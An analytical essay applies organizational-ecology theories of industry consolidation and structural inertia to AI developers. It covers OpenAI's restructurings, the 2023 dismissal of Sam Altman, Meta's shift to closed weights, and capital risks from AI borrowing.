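Freeman and Hannan proposed that specialists survive better when bad spells are short and frequent, because they can wait them out without maintaining breadth they seldom need, and that generalists do better when bad spells are long and severe. They tested this in 1983 on restaurants in 18 California cities, classifying them by their menus. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, the results strongly supported the prediction for long swings in demand but only weakly supported the one for short swings.

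AI developers face both short and long bad spells. A developer might fall behind on the rankings for a few months, and one with loyal customers in a single field could probably survive that. Two years without new investment would be a longer spell, which Google could survive more easily because it has other income. Restaurants are an imperfect guide to AI, however, because they are cheap to open and large ones have no great cost advantage over small ones.

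Glenn Carroll's theory of resource partitioning, published in 1985, deals with industries where size matters. Most customers want similar things and form the centre of the market, while smaller groups with unusual tastes lie around the edge. At first many generalists compete for the centre, and the losers move outward and crowd out specialists. Eventually only a few very large generalists remain. Each covers more of the market than the earlier generalists did, but together they cover somewhat less, which leaves room for specialists. American brewing is the best-known example. The number of companies fell to a few dozen by the early 1980s, and then hundreds of small brewers opened alongside the large ones.

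Dobrev and colleagues tested this too. They measured concentration by the four largest firms' share of production, and a firm's niche by the range of horsepower across its models. They found that high concentration raised the failure rate more than tenfold for relatively large firms, but by only about 50% for very small ones, which made 50 cars a year or fewer.

These figures compare full concentration with none, but the top four carmakers always made at least 31 percent of the cars. Over the range that occurred, the same coefficients imply roughly a fivefold rise for larger firms and a rise of about 40 percent for the smallest. So concentration was still bad for the smallest carmakers, though far less so than for mid-sized ones.

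Offering a wide range of engines protected firms when market concentration was low and endangered them when it was high. Wayne Works, Martin Wasp and Napoleon Motors all began well in the 1920s, then extended their ranges into the centre of the market and lost to much larger rivals. Crowding, meaning the presence of many competitors with similar engines, raised the failure rate in a fragmented market and lowered it in a concentrated one, which Dobrev and colleagues attribute to cooperation among the established firms.

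General assistants and coding tools are the centre of the AI market. Moonshot, MiniMax and Mistral offer general models there but have a small fraction of the leaders' revenue, so they resemble the mid-sized carmakers. On this theory, they are more likely to fail than a developer that concentrates on medicine or on customers who refuse to depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

But even if resource partitioning keeps specialists alive, it may not preserve many *frontier* developers. Like Baichuan, a specialist can build on someone else's open-weight model instead of training its own. Training a frontier model costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so there is no frontier equivalent of the workshop that made 50 cars a year. The edge of the market could support hundreds of AI companies while the number of frontier developers fell to three or four.

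### Klepper's theory of shakeouts

The economist Steven Klepper explained consolidation without assuming a carrying capacity in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996). He began from the fact that a firm pays for an improvement once but gains from it on every unit it sells. If a $5 billion training run let a developer charge 10 percent more, a developer with $65 billion in annual sales would bring in an extra $6.5 billion a year, while one with $1 billion in sales would bring in an extra $100 million.

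Larger firms have reason to do more research, and that research makes them larger. Because expanding quickly is expensive, early entrants benefit from having had longer to grow. As costs and prices fall, small newcomers can no longer make a profit, so new firms stop entering. The smallest and least capable firms then leave, even if total sales are still growing.

Klepper and Kenneth Simons tested part of this on American television makers in *Dominance by Birthright* (2000). The number of firms peaked at about 90 in 1951 and then fell steeply. Companies that had made radios survived longer than other entrants and came to dominate the industry. Related experience therefore mattered as well as an early start. That may be why Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI, could overtake it despite being six years younger.

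The revenue figures fit Klepper's theory well. Stewart (2026) reports October estimates in *The Epoch Brief* that six leading Chinese companies have $11 billion of annualized revenue between them, about a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI have. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has also fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over the past three years, or around 13-fold a year. If a developer's prices followed the market but its model did not improve, it would need roughly 13 times as much use after a year to earn the same revenue, and few small developers can expect that much growth.

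The open-weight lag is harder to reconcile with the theory. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer lag for cybersecurity. The leaders also have stronger models that they have not released, so their full lead must be larger than any of these figures.

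Even so, Moonshot is only months behind Anthropic with about a sixty-fifth of its revenue. Klepper's advantage depends on a firm keeping the benefit of its research, and competitors can avoid part of the cost of that research by reading published methods, hiring researchers or training on a leading model's outputs. A three-month lead is still valuable when customers will pay for the best model, as many programmers evidently do, but it is a much weaker barrier than the difference in revenue would suggest.

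Klepper's account is probably the best guide to which developers will make money, but less useful for predicting which will be able to train a near-frontier model. If the lag behind the frontier stays at a few months, several developers could remain close to it with modest revenue, provided that a parent company, a state or patient investors fund them. If the lag grows to two years, small developers will be much less likely to survive.

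### A shortage of capital

All these theories describe competition under more or less normal conditions. Developers could also fail because lenders and investors stop supplying money, regardless of how many competitors they have or how good their models are. In the equations, such a shortage would change c and k, which represent outside conditions, but not the effects of density.

The invented industry settled at about 26 developers. If a shortage of capital halved the founding rate at every density, the industry would settle at about 16. If the shortage also raised the failure rate by half at every density, the number would fall to about three, because each loss would remove some of the benefit that the remaining developers got from one another. Someone who looked only at the final number could mistake this decline for an ordinary shakeout.

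Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the American railways could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railway building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). EconoFact recounts that railway companies had borrowed heavily to build new lines. When they offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed.

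It is unclear whether the AI boom is larger than the railway boom was relative to the economy. Fortune puts peak railway spending at nearly 5 percent of American GDP, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at 2.2 percent and AI spending at 3.6 percent. The source of the money matters more for survival than the size of the boom. Fortune notes that investors used to be reassured that big technology companies were paying for much of the AI boom out of profits, which railway companies could not do.

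Borrowing has since grown. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread. Credit may already be tightening. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June and only $23 billion in September. Bond sales vary from month to month, so the drop is a warning sign but doesn't prove there is a bust.

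Developers are especially exposed because their suppliers are also their investors. Wheeler said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, points out that chip and cloud companies are among the biggest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy those companies' products. In good times this may keep more developers in business, since a supplier with a stake in a developer wants it to have enough chips. In a crisis, if one cloud company cut spending, a developer could lose its computing power, its funding and part of its stock-market value in the same month.

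Ramzanali draws a comparison with the dot-com crash. Of an estimated 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded in the late 1990s and early 2000s, 4,800 no longer existed by the middle of 2003. That is roughly half to two thirds, though most were far smaller than any frontier developer.

Wheeler's conclusion depends on the dominant firms still having cash. Ramzanali expects the big cloud companies to halt data-centre construction and cut research if the boom ends, and a company making those cuts may not want to take on a developer that loses money. Cheap deals to license a developer's technology and hire its researchers seem more likely than full takeovers, since the buyer avoids the developer's debts. Such deals were already common in 2024, when money was plentiful.

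A bust could also make it easier for new developers to start. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that the research behind open-weight models could be a lasting asset for later innovators if the boom collapses. Any models a bankrupt developer had already released would remain, just as the track remained when a railway went bankrupt. New founders would still have to buy computing power, although it would presumably be cheaper.

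### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these processes may be at work at once, but they should leave different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Density dependence | Foundings recover after several developers leave, even though training costs stay high | Foundings stay rare after the number of developers falls back to ten |
| Resource partitioning | Developers with distinct customers keep training frontier models as the leaders grow | Specialists survive only by building on other companies' models |
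| Klepper's shakeout | Small developers leave first, and the open-weight lag lengthens | Small developers stay within a few months of the leaders for years |
| Shortage of capital | Developers of all sizes get into trouble together, starting with those that must soon repay debts | Exits continue at the same rate while funding is plentiful |

The early evidence is against resource partitioning as a way of preserving frontier developers, given what happened to Baichuan. The evidence on Klepper's theory is mixed. There is almost no evidence on the effects of density, because it has hardly changed since 2023.

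A statistician could still fit the equations to the AI industry, but the results would be close to meaningless. The most elaborate model of carmakers had 37 parameters estimated from 2,051 exits, or about 55 exits per parameter. Even then, the results for two of the six hypotheses were not statistically significant at the usual level. The failure equation above has only three unknowns, but at most six of the twelve AI developers founded from 2021 to 2023 had exited by February 2026. If researchers followed the carmaker study and did not count mergers as failures, they might have as few as two exits to work with.

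The range of densities is another obstacle. If the invented failure equation were exactly right for AI, the failure rate would be 10.5 percent a year with eight developers and 7.5 percent with seventeen. Over 35 developer-years, we would expect 3.7 failures at the first rate and 2.6 at the second, a difference of about one company. In the equation, the failure rate starts to rise only above 20 developers, so even much better data from this range would show a steady fall and no sign of a carrying capacity.

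Developers also differ too much in size to be counted equally. Density falls by one whether OpenAI or MiniMax closes, though OpenAI has fifty times the revenue. Ecologists have tried weighting organizations by size, but Singh and Lumsden report that the findings for density then depend heavily on the details of the model. In AI, the weighted total would mostly track Anthropic and OpenAI, which have about 90 percent of the revenue in Stewart's figures.

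Finally, the exits were probably not independent. If the three licensing-and-hiring deals of 2024 count as one event, only four separate exits are left to explain.

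## Why would selection favour organizations that resist change?

Theories of density and shakeouts predict how many firms an industry can support, but not how the surviving firms will work. Hannan and Freeman addressed that question in their 1984 article *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*. In 1977 they had treated resistance to change as a given. They now argued that selection produces it, because organizations survive by being dependable, and what makes them dependable also makes them hard to change.

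### The argument of 1984

Hannan and Freeman thought formal organizations have two advantages over looser groups of people. One is reliability, meaning they deliver a product or service at the promised time and quality, with little variation. The other is accountability, meaning they can document how they used resources and reached decisions. Customers and investors may value both more than efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, give the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service. On 12 June 1961 it flew an extra aircraft for a single passenger because the scheduled flight was full. The extra flight lost money, but the publicity more than made up for it.

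Accountability matters most when a product carries serious risks. Patients want a licensed doctor who follows accepted procedures, and a hospital may need to prove that its doctors followed them more than it needs every patient to recover. Accountability is not the same as safety, and the difference matters a great deal for AI developers.

To be reliable and accountable, an organization needs much the same structure tomorrow as it has today. Hannan and Freeman called such a structure reproducible. Reproducibility comes partly from standard routines and partly from institutionalization, in which members come to see the organization's goals and arrangements as the proper ones. Both make change harder, because staff have to unlearn the routines, and those who benefit from the present arrangements defend them.

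Suppose an industry starts with 100 firms. Half are flexible but erratic, and 15 percent of them fail each year. The other half are inert but dependable, and 5 percent of them fail each year. After ten years, about 10 flexible firms and 30 inert ones remain. The inert share has risen from half to three quarters through failures alone, without any firm becoming more inert or any manager choosing inertia.

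Hannan and Freeman also defined inertia relative to the environment, so an organization is inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than its surroundings change. A hospital that takes three years to reorganize is inert if the rules of medicine change every year, but not if they change every thirty years. An AI developer that reorganized every year could still be inert if the technology changed every few months.

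### Core features and the cost of changing them

Hannan and Freeman listed four core features of an organization: its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. An organization attracts money, staff and customers because of these features, so changing them risks losing that support. Peripheral features, such as joint ventures or directors shared with other firms, protect the core and are easier to change.

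A core change makes an organization less reliable for a while, even if the new arrangement is better. Staff have to learn new roles, old routines stop working before new ones are ready, and outsiders may wonder what the organization's purpose is now. Hannan and Freeman therefore expected core changes to raise the failure rate, especially in complex organizations, where changes take longer.

They also thought a core change could make an old organization as likely to fail as a new one. Suppose new firms in some industry fail at 20 percent a year and twenty-year-old firms at 4 percent. If a twenty-year-old firm replaced its core technology and lost all the benefits of age, its annual risk would rise from 4 to 20 percent, then fall as its new routines settled. The firm could fail during that period even if the change would eventually have saved it.

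How far a change sets a firm back depends on why new organizations are fragile. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe suggested in 1965 that they struggle because their members have to learn unfamiliar roles and coordinate with one another, and because the organizations have to win customers from established competitors. Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, studied voluntary social service organizations and found more support for external legitimacy, meaning acceptance by outsiders, than for internal coordination as the explanation. If this holds elsewhere, a firm that reorganizes internally but keeps its customers' trust shouldn't become as fragile as a newcomer. A change that makes outsiders doubt the firm's purpose would be more dangerous.

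### How one change sets off others

In 2003, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll wrote in *Cascading Organizational Change* that limiting the theory to the four core features "now seems unfounded", and that researchers had called a very wide variety of features core. They proposed instead to judge a change by how many further changes it sets off.

General Motors is one of their examples. In 1920 the company adopted a plan to coordinate its largely independent divisions from the centre without putting them under rigid central command. According to Alfred Sloan, who later headed the company, the plan did not settle which decisions belonged to the divisions and which to headquarters. The company then had to change its product policy, coordination and finances to fit the plan.

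In the model, a change in one unit of an organization can put other units in violation of the new rules until they adjust. The total time spent reorganizing is the sum of these adjustment periods, even when they overlap. It grows with intricacy, which is how closely the units depend on one another, and with viscosity, which is how long a unit typically takes to adjust. Units that are reorganizing miss more opportunities, so the organization loses resources and becomes more likely to fail. In simplified form:

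extra opportunities missed = T × a × (q − p)

Here T is the total reorganizing time, a is the number of opportunities per unit per month, q is the chance that a unit misses an opportunity while reorganizing, and p is the chance that it would miss one otherwise. Suppose a courier firm replaces its vans with bicycles and then has to change its depots, hiring, insurance and prices. Each department has one chance a month to win a large contract, and it misses 10 percent of these chances in normal times but 40 percent while reorganizing.

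| Firm | Departments affected | Months each | Department-months | Extra contracts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3.6 |
| More closely connected | 8 | 3 | 24 | 7.2 |
| Slower to adjust | 4 | 6 | 24 | 7.2 |

Now suppose the manager of the original firm foresees changes in only two departments. The manager expects the firm to miss 1.8 extra contracts and goes ahead because bicycles should bring in 3 new ones. The firm actually misses 3.6 and ends up worse off. A firm whose staff had blocked the change would have done better, even if they understood the consequences no better than the manager did.

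Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved in *The evolution of inertia* that, under their assumptions, median inertia in a closed population (one that no newcomers join) rises over time. Selection for inertia is stronger in intricate organizations and in opaque ones, where people cannot see how the units are connected. It is weaker where an organization's culture rules out many possible designs.

Xerox is a plausible case of opacity. In 1999 it consolidated 36 billing centres into three while also moving 15,000 sales staff from geographical units to industry units. Billing errors multiplied, sales fell, and the company ousted its new chief executive within 18 months. But Xerox survived, and it was also facing strong new competitors, so the reorganization can't account for all of its troubles.

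The proofs only show what follows from their assumptions, the most important of which is that reorganizing units miss more opportunities. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) also makes a testable prediction, that the risk of failure rises the longer an organization spends reorganizing. If a change simply made a firm new again, its risk should instead jump at once and then decline. Both could be true if the risk builds up during the reorganization and falls afterwards, but to test this a researcher would need to know when the reorganization ended, which companies seldom announce.

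### How the risk of failure changes with age

If organizations become more reliable as they age, older ones should fail less often. Ecologists call the high risk of new organizations the liability of newness. In a competing pattern, the liability of adolescence, a new organization starts with money and goodwill that protect it for a while, and its risk peaks when they run out. In another, the liability of obsolescence, an organization stays much as it was founded while its surroundings change, so its risk rises with age. *Drifting Tastes, Inertia, and Organizational Viability* (Le Mens, Hannan and Polos, 2011) starts from the premise that organizations generally lose their competitive edge as they get older.

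| Pattern | Failure rate | What to expect in a young industry |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | Highest at the start, then falls | Many early failures, then fewer unless new firms keep opening |
| Adolescence | Low at first, peaks after a few years, then falls | A quiet start, then a wave of failures |
| Obsolescence | Rises with age | Few failures for years, with the oldest firms at most risk later |

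Singh and Lumsden judged in 1990 that most of the evidence supported the liability of newness. They also objected that the average failure rate can fall with age because the firms most likely to fail go first, even if no firm becomes safer. In the invented industry of 100 firms, the average falls from 10 percent a year to about 7.5 percent over ten years because most of the erratic firms have gone. Hannan allowed for such hidden differences in models he estimated in 1988, and he still found that failure fell with age. New organizations are also usually small, and small organizations fail more often at any age, so a study that leaves out size can mistake its effect for that of age.

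The AI exits so far look most like the liability of adolescence, in which the risk of failure peaks some time after founding. Six of the twelve developers founded between 2021 and 2023 had exited by February 2026, each roughly two to three years after founding. If exits were equally likely at every age, the chance that all six would come after a developer's first year would be about 8 percent. This is weak evidence, since three of the exits were part of the same wave of deals in 2024. None of the twelve is old enough to show how often developers fail at ten or twenty years.

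Obsolescence could still be the main danger for the survivors. In most industries ecologists would look for it over decades, but it depends on how fast the environment changes as well as on an organization's age. If the environment changes quickly, an AI developer might become obsolete eight years after its founding.

### Whether organizations change less as they age

In the field's first decade, organizational ecologists mostly counted foundings and failures. In 1988 Carroll described adaptive change as "not impossible, or even rare" but severely constrained. Researchers soon began to test this claim about how often organizations change. Hannan and Freeman had predicted that core changes would become rarer as organizations aged.

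| Organizations | Change with age |
|---|---|
| 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto, 1970–82 | Core change became rarer and peripheral change more common, once the analysis allowed for time since the last change |
| Day-care centres in Toronto | Strategic change peaked twice, once in adolescence and once in old age |
| Health maintenance organizations | Older ones took longer to convert from nonprofit to for-profit |
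| American business magazines | Every kind of change studied became rarer |
| Semiconductor companies | Strategy moved further from the original one |

The results Singh and Lumsden collected lean towards the prediction. The semiconductor finding is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because a company can move further from its original strategy every year even as its yearly changes get smaller. The findings on voluntary organizations depended heavily on the method. Every feature studied seemed to change more often with age before the researchers allowed for the time since the last change.

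Kelly and Amburgey added evidence from 136 American airlines, which they followed from 1962 to 1985, a period that included the end of federal control over fares and entry in October 1978. They recorded four changes of strategy: starting to carry several kinds of load (passengers, mail, parcels or heavy freight), going back to one kind, buying into new kinds of business, and selling off subsidiaries. Older airlines were significantly less likely to make two of these changes, going back to one kind of load and buying into new kinds of business. Size had a weaker effect, reducing the likelihood of only one change.

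The airlines' response to deregulation is harder to interpret. Kelly and Amburgey expected deregulation to prompt more change, but changes at the corporate level became much rarer. By their estimates, an airline was about 88 percent less likely to buy into new kinds of business after 1978, even allowing for its earlier changes. They counted this against inertia theory. But Hannan and Freeman defined inertia as a slow response to the environment, so the fact that few airlines changed strategy after deregulation seems to support the theory at least as much as it contradicts it.

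Kelly and Amburgey suggested that airlines stopped diversifying so they could put their money into flying. This explains why they bought fewer businesses, but not why they also sold fewer subsidiaries. There were only ten such sales, however, so there is little to explain. Foundings and failures both rose sharply after deregulation, as the ecological account of industry change predicts.

Organizations elsewhere responded differently to upheaval. The Toronto voluntary organizations changed core features more often during two periods of new legislation, while day-care centres changed less often when capital became more expensive. Their response probably depends on whether an upheaval brings new opportunities or takes away the means to pursue them.

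Kelly and Amburgey also found that airlines tended to repeat earlier changes. An airline that had once bought into a new kind of business was about eight times as likely to do so again. They called this momentum and proposed that inertia should include continuing in the same direction when circumstances have changed. Under this definition, a company could change constantly and still be inert. However, part of the effect may come from lasting differences between airlines, since a carrier whose owners like acquisitions will make several even if none leads to the next.

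### Whether core change raises the failure rate

Singh, House and Tucker first tested this prediction in 1986, with mixed results. According to Kelly and Amburgey's summary, voluntary organizations that changed their service area or sponsor were more likely to fail, but changes of goals or structure had no such effect. Singh, House and Tucker also found that replacing the chief executive, which they treated as a peripheral change, was associated with a lower failure rate. In Heather Haveman's 1990 study of California savings and loan associations, banks that specialized in home mortgages, three core changes raised the failure rate and five had no clear effect.

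These counts depend on what qualifies as core. Kelly and Amburgey list structure among the core features in the 1986 study, but Singh and Lumsden give it as an example of a peripheral feature. If structure were counted as peripheral, two of the three core changes would be harmful.

The airline study covered 136 carriers, 62 of which failed. Kelly and Amburgey counted an airline as failed if it closed or if another company absorbed it, and leaving out the takeovers made no difference to the results. They found that none of the four changes significantly affected survival. The table shows their estimates as multipliers of the failure rate, so 1.00 means no effect and 2.00 means double the rate.

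| Change of strategy | Times observed | Failure rate multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To one kind of load | 20 | 0.85 | 0.46–1.56 |
| To several kinds of load | 25 | 1.30 | 0.64–2.64 |
| Selling off subsidiaries | 10 | 2.05 | 0.69–6.11 |
| Buying into new kinds of business | 34 | 0.60 | 0.26–1.39 |

Kelly and Amburgey call their coefficients standardized, but the sizes make more sense as the effect of a single change, which is how they are used in the table. On this reading, the study rules out very little. Selling off subsidiaries, for example, could have cut the failure rate by a third or multiplied it by six. The finding that change was "unrelated" to survival means only that 62 failures and a few dozen changes were too few to show a relationship.

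The design also made a temporary danger from change hard to detect. Kelly and Amburgey counted all the changes an airline had made, so in 1980 a change from 1965 had as much weight as one from the month before. If the risk lasts two or three years, as it might if change makes a firm new again, the danger would have passed in most of the years when a change still counted.

Kelly and Amburgey also did not measure some of the largest changes of the period, a gap they acknowledge. After deregulation, airlines moved from linear routes to hub networks, introduced complicated fares and frequent-flyer programmes, and agreed lower pay scales for new staff. An airline that rebuilt its whole network but still carried mostly passengers would count as unchanged.

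The three studies together tested sixteen core changes, and five significantly raised the failure rate. If none of the sixteen had a real effect, we would expect about one significant result by chance, in either direction. So some core changes are probably dangerous. The other eleven results don't show that most core changes are harmless, because small studies miss moderate effects.

### Separating the disruption from the new position

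A core change affects survival in two ways. The process of changing disrupts the organization, while the content of the change puts it in a new position, which may be better or worse than the old one. If the disruption raises a firm's failure rate by 50 percent and the new position cuts it by 40 percent, the rate falls by 10 percent overall (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). A researcher who measured only the total would probably report no effect and miss both effects, which could have happened with the airlines.

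*Organizational Environments in Flux* (Haveman, Russo and Meyer, 2001) applied the distinction to hospitals and savings and loan associations in California. It argued that sudden, major changes in regulation make old routines useless, so that failing to change becomes dangerous and the content of a core change is more likely to be beneficial. It found that such regulatory changes led organizations to move into different lines of business and replace their chief executives, and that both responses affected later financial performance. Effects on financial performance do not establish effects on survival, however, because an organization can do badly for years without failing.

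The two effects should differ in timing, because disruption fades while the new position lasts. A researcher could also separate them by studying a courier firm that switched from vans to bicycles. Comparing it with firms that kept their vans would give the total effect of switching. Comparing it with firms that always used bicycles would show how much the disruption of switching hurt it, provided the firms were otherwise alike.

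Firms that change often aren't comparable to firms that don't. Firms in trouble may change out of desperation, which would make change look more dangerous than it is. Or only firms with plenty of cash may be able to afford to change, which would make it look safer than it is. A randomized experiment would solve this problem, but researchers can't make a random half of a country's airlines change strategy.

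Ownership may also affect how willing an organization is to change. *Governance Form and Organizational Adaptation* compared customer-owned savings and loans, known as mutuals, with shareholder-owned ones during the upheavals of the 1980s. The mutuals were slightly less likely to move away from home mortgages but were "in no sense inertial", and they performed better overall. This fits the idea that a little caution helps when the alternatives are risky. But the difference in willingness to change was small, so something else about mutuals may explain most of their advantage.

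### Whether inertia itself helps organizations survive

Hannan and Freeman's argument requires that older organizations change less, that core change is dangerous, and that inert organizations survive *because* reproducible structures make them reliable and accountable. The airline results cast some doubt on the last claim. Older airlines were less likely to make some core changes, but Kelly and Amburgey found no evidence that they were less likely to fail than younger airlines of the same size. If resistance to change had protected them much, they should have failed less often, although the estimate may be off because founding records before 1926 were missing.

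Size did protect airlines. Kelly and Amburgey estimate that an airline with ten times the assets of another had a failure rate about a third lower. But large airlines were not clearly more inert, so inertia is an unlikely explanation. Singh and Lumsden report simpler explanations from other research: large organizations can raise money more easily, bear the costs of regulation better, and offer staff more secure careers.

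Kelly and Amburgey chose airlines because they face strong pressure to be reliable and accountable, but they did not measure how reliable or accountable each airline was. To test the argument directly, researchers would need data on each airline's punctuality, cancellations or quality of records. They could then check whether the airlines that did better on these measures lasted longer and were also slower to change. Without such data, the claim that reliability helps organizations survive is supported mainly by its plausibility.

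There is decent evidence that core features become harder to change with age and that some core changes are dangerous, but much weaker evidence that selection favours inertia because inertia comes with reliability. The firms that survive a shakeout could be large, old and slow to change simply because they had easier access to money, and they might be no more dependable than the firms that failed.

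## How far have AI developers changed, and did change endanger them?

According to inertia theory, organizations seldom change their goals, forms of authority, core technology or marketing strategy, and they risk failure when they do. Leading AI developers have made several such changes since 2015, and most of these developers found it easier to raise money afterwards. OpenAI came closer to breaking up than any of the others did, in November 2023, when its board dismissed its chief executive and nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

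### Stated goals and authority

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, free from the need to make a profit. Its official goal has stayed mostly the same. In its tax filing for 2023, it still described its aim as building AI that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need for financial return. In the filing for 2024, it dropped the word "safely" and the clause about financial return. The new wording probably changed little in practice, because OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020.

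OpenAI changed its authority structure much more. In March 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the plan. OpenAI dropped that part of it in May 2025.

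OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on returns and made the business a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit holds 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. But many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two are less separate than this structure suggests.

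OpenAI made this change largely to raise money, and it succeeded. SoftBank had reserved the right to halve a $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025, and in early 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue that year, but there is no good reason to blame the restructuring. The new structure may not last. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement if the agreement made a stock-market listing difficult.

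xAI changed its formal purpose more quietly. It started in 2023 as a benefit corporation and had given up that status by May 2024, the month it raised $6 billion. The press did not report this until August 2025, so customers and the public had no chance to object at the time.

### Technology and customers

In its early years, OpenAI trained programs to play video games and a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. After GPT-3 in 2020 it concentrated on language models, and by 2021 it had closed its robotics team. The company owes its success to this change of core technology. DeepMind later made a similar move from games and science towards its Gemini models. Since then the leading developers have improved the same basic technology.

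Meta reversed its marketing strategy most clearly. From July 2023 it let anyone download its main models, called Llama, and a year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that openness was best for Meta and for the world. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale AI's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights closed, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. A month earlier, Baciak and colleagues had classed Meta as an open developer.

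Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, announced in November that he would leave, and later founded AMI Labs. Advertising pays for Meta's research, so the company's funding was never in danger. Muse Spark did much better than Llama 4 in independent tests, but Meta had also replaced the laboratory's leaders, hired expensive researchers and bought more computing power, so the switch to closed weights may not have contributed to the improvement.

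Moonshot made the opposite change. It had kept its best models closed and advertised its chatbot, Kimi, heavily. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, it cut its advertising, and that July it published the weights of Kimi K2. It now makes the best open-weight model. If a developer's models can improve after either change, the choice between open and closed probably matters less than how well the developer trains them.

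### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that the details remain contested.

Formally, OpenAI's board was replacing one person under existing rules, which Singh, House and Tucker would have counted as a peripheral change. In practice, however, OpenAI's executives had been running the company with the support of its staff and investors. If the dismissal had stood, the board would have gained real authority over them, which is a core change.

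Staff and investors resisted Altman's dismissal at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without Altman. He returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

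Inertia theory is consistent with this outcome, since Hannan and Freeman listed internal politics among the forces that keep organizations from changing. But it doesn't explain why employees fought the replacement of one executive but accepted new legal structures in 2019 and 2025. Those changes were larger, but they brought in money, whereas the dismissal put the value of employees' shares at risk. Their threat to quit was also credible, because Microsoft had promised them jobs. Some employees probably signed out of loyalty, or because everyone around them was signing. But staff bargaining power is the better explanation, because it accounts for both the revolt in 2023 and the absence of one in 2019 and 2025.

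Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so if the staff had moved there, the result would have looked much like the licensing-and-hiring deal Microsoft made with Inflection four months later. OpenAI might have survived as a legal entity with a few dozen employees and no means of training another model. A mass departure of staff is probably the main way an attempted change could be fatal to a company whose most valuable people can leave within days.

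### Founders' ideas about employment

The best evidence on how change affects staff comes from *Labor Pains* (2001), a study of young technology firms by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton. It used data from a Stanford University project that followed more than 150 Silicon Valley firms from the mid-1990s. All were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees when they joined the sample.

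The researchers asked founders how they had first imagined employment in the company, and asked chief executives how they saw it now. They sorted the answers by what tied people to the firm (affection for it, interesting work or pay), how it chose them, and how it controlled their work. A few combinations were common. In the "star" model, for example, a firm recruited elite specialists, gave them challenging problems and left them largely alone. In the "commitment" model, it chose people who fitted its culture and hoped they would stay long.

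Firms that changed their founders' model lost more employees, especially the longest-serving ones, and these departures hurt later performance. The researchers attributed the departures to disenchantment among long-serving employees. A later article from the same project, *Organizational Identities and the Hazard of Change* (2006), found that changing the model also made firms more likely to fail.

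OpenAI seems to fit the pattern. It began with something close to the star model and became a large product company, and by late 2024 only three of its eleven founders remained. But several had left before the 2019 restructuring, so the change can't explain all of the departures. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there, which could be because Anthropic has changed less. They also have a financial reason to stay. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion.

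Departures can hurt a developer without making it fail. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, as OpenAI was becoming more commercial, and Anthropic later overtook it. Former OpenAI leaders also founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab within about a year of the 2023 crisis. A researcher who recorded only whether OpenAI survived would miss these competitors.

### Anthropic's share structure

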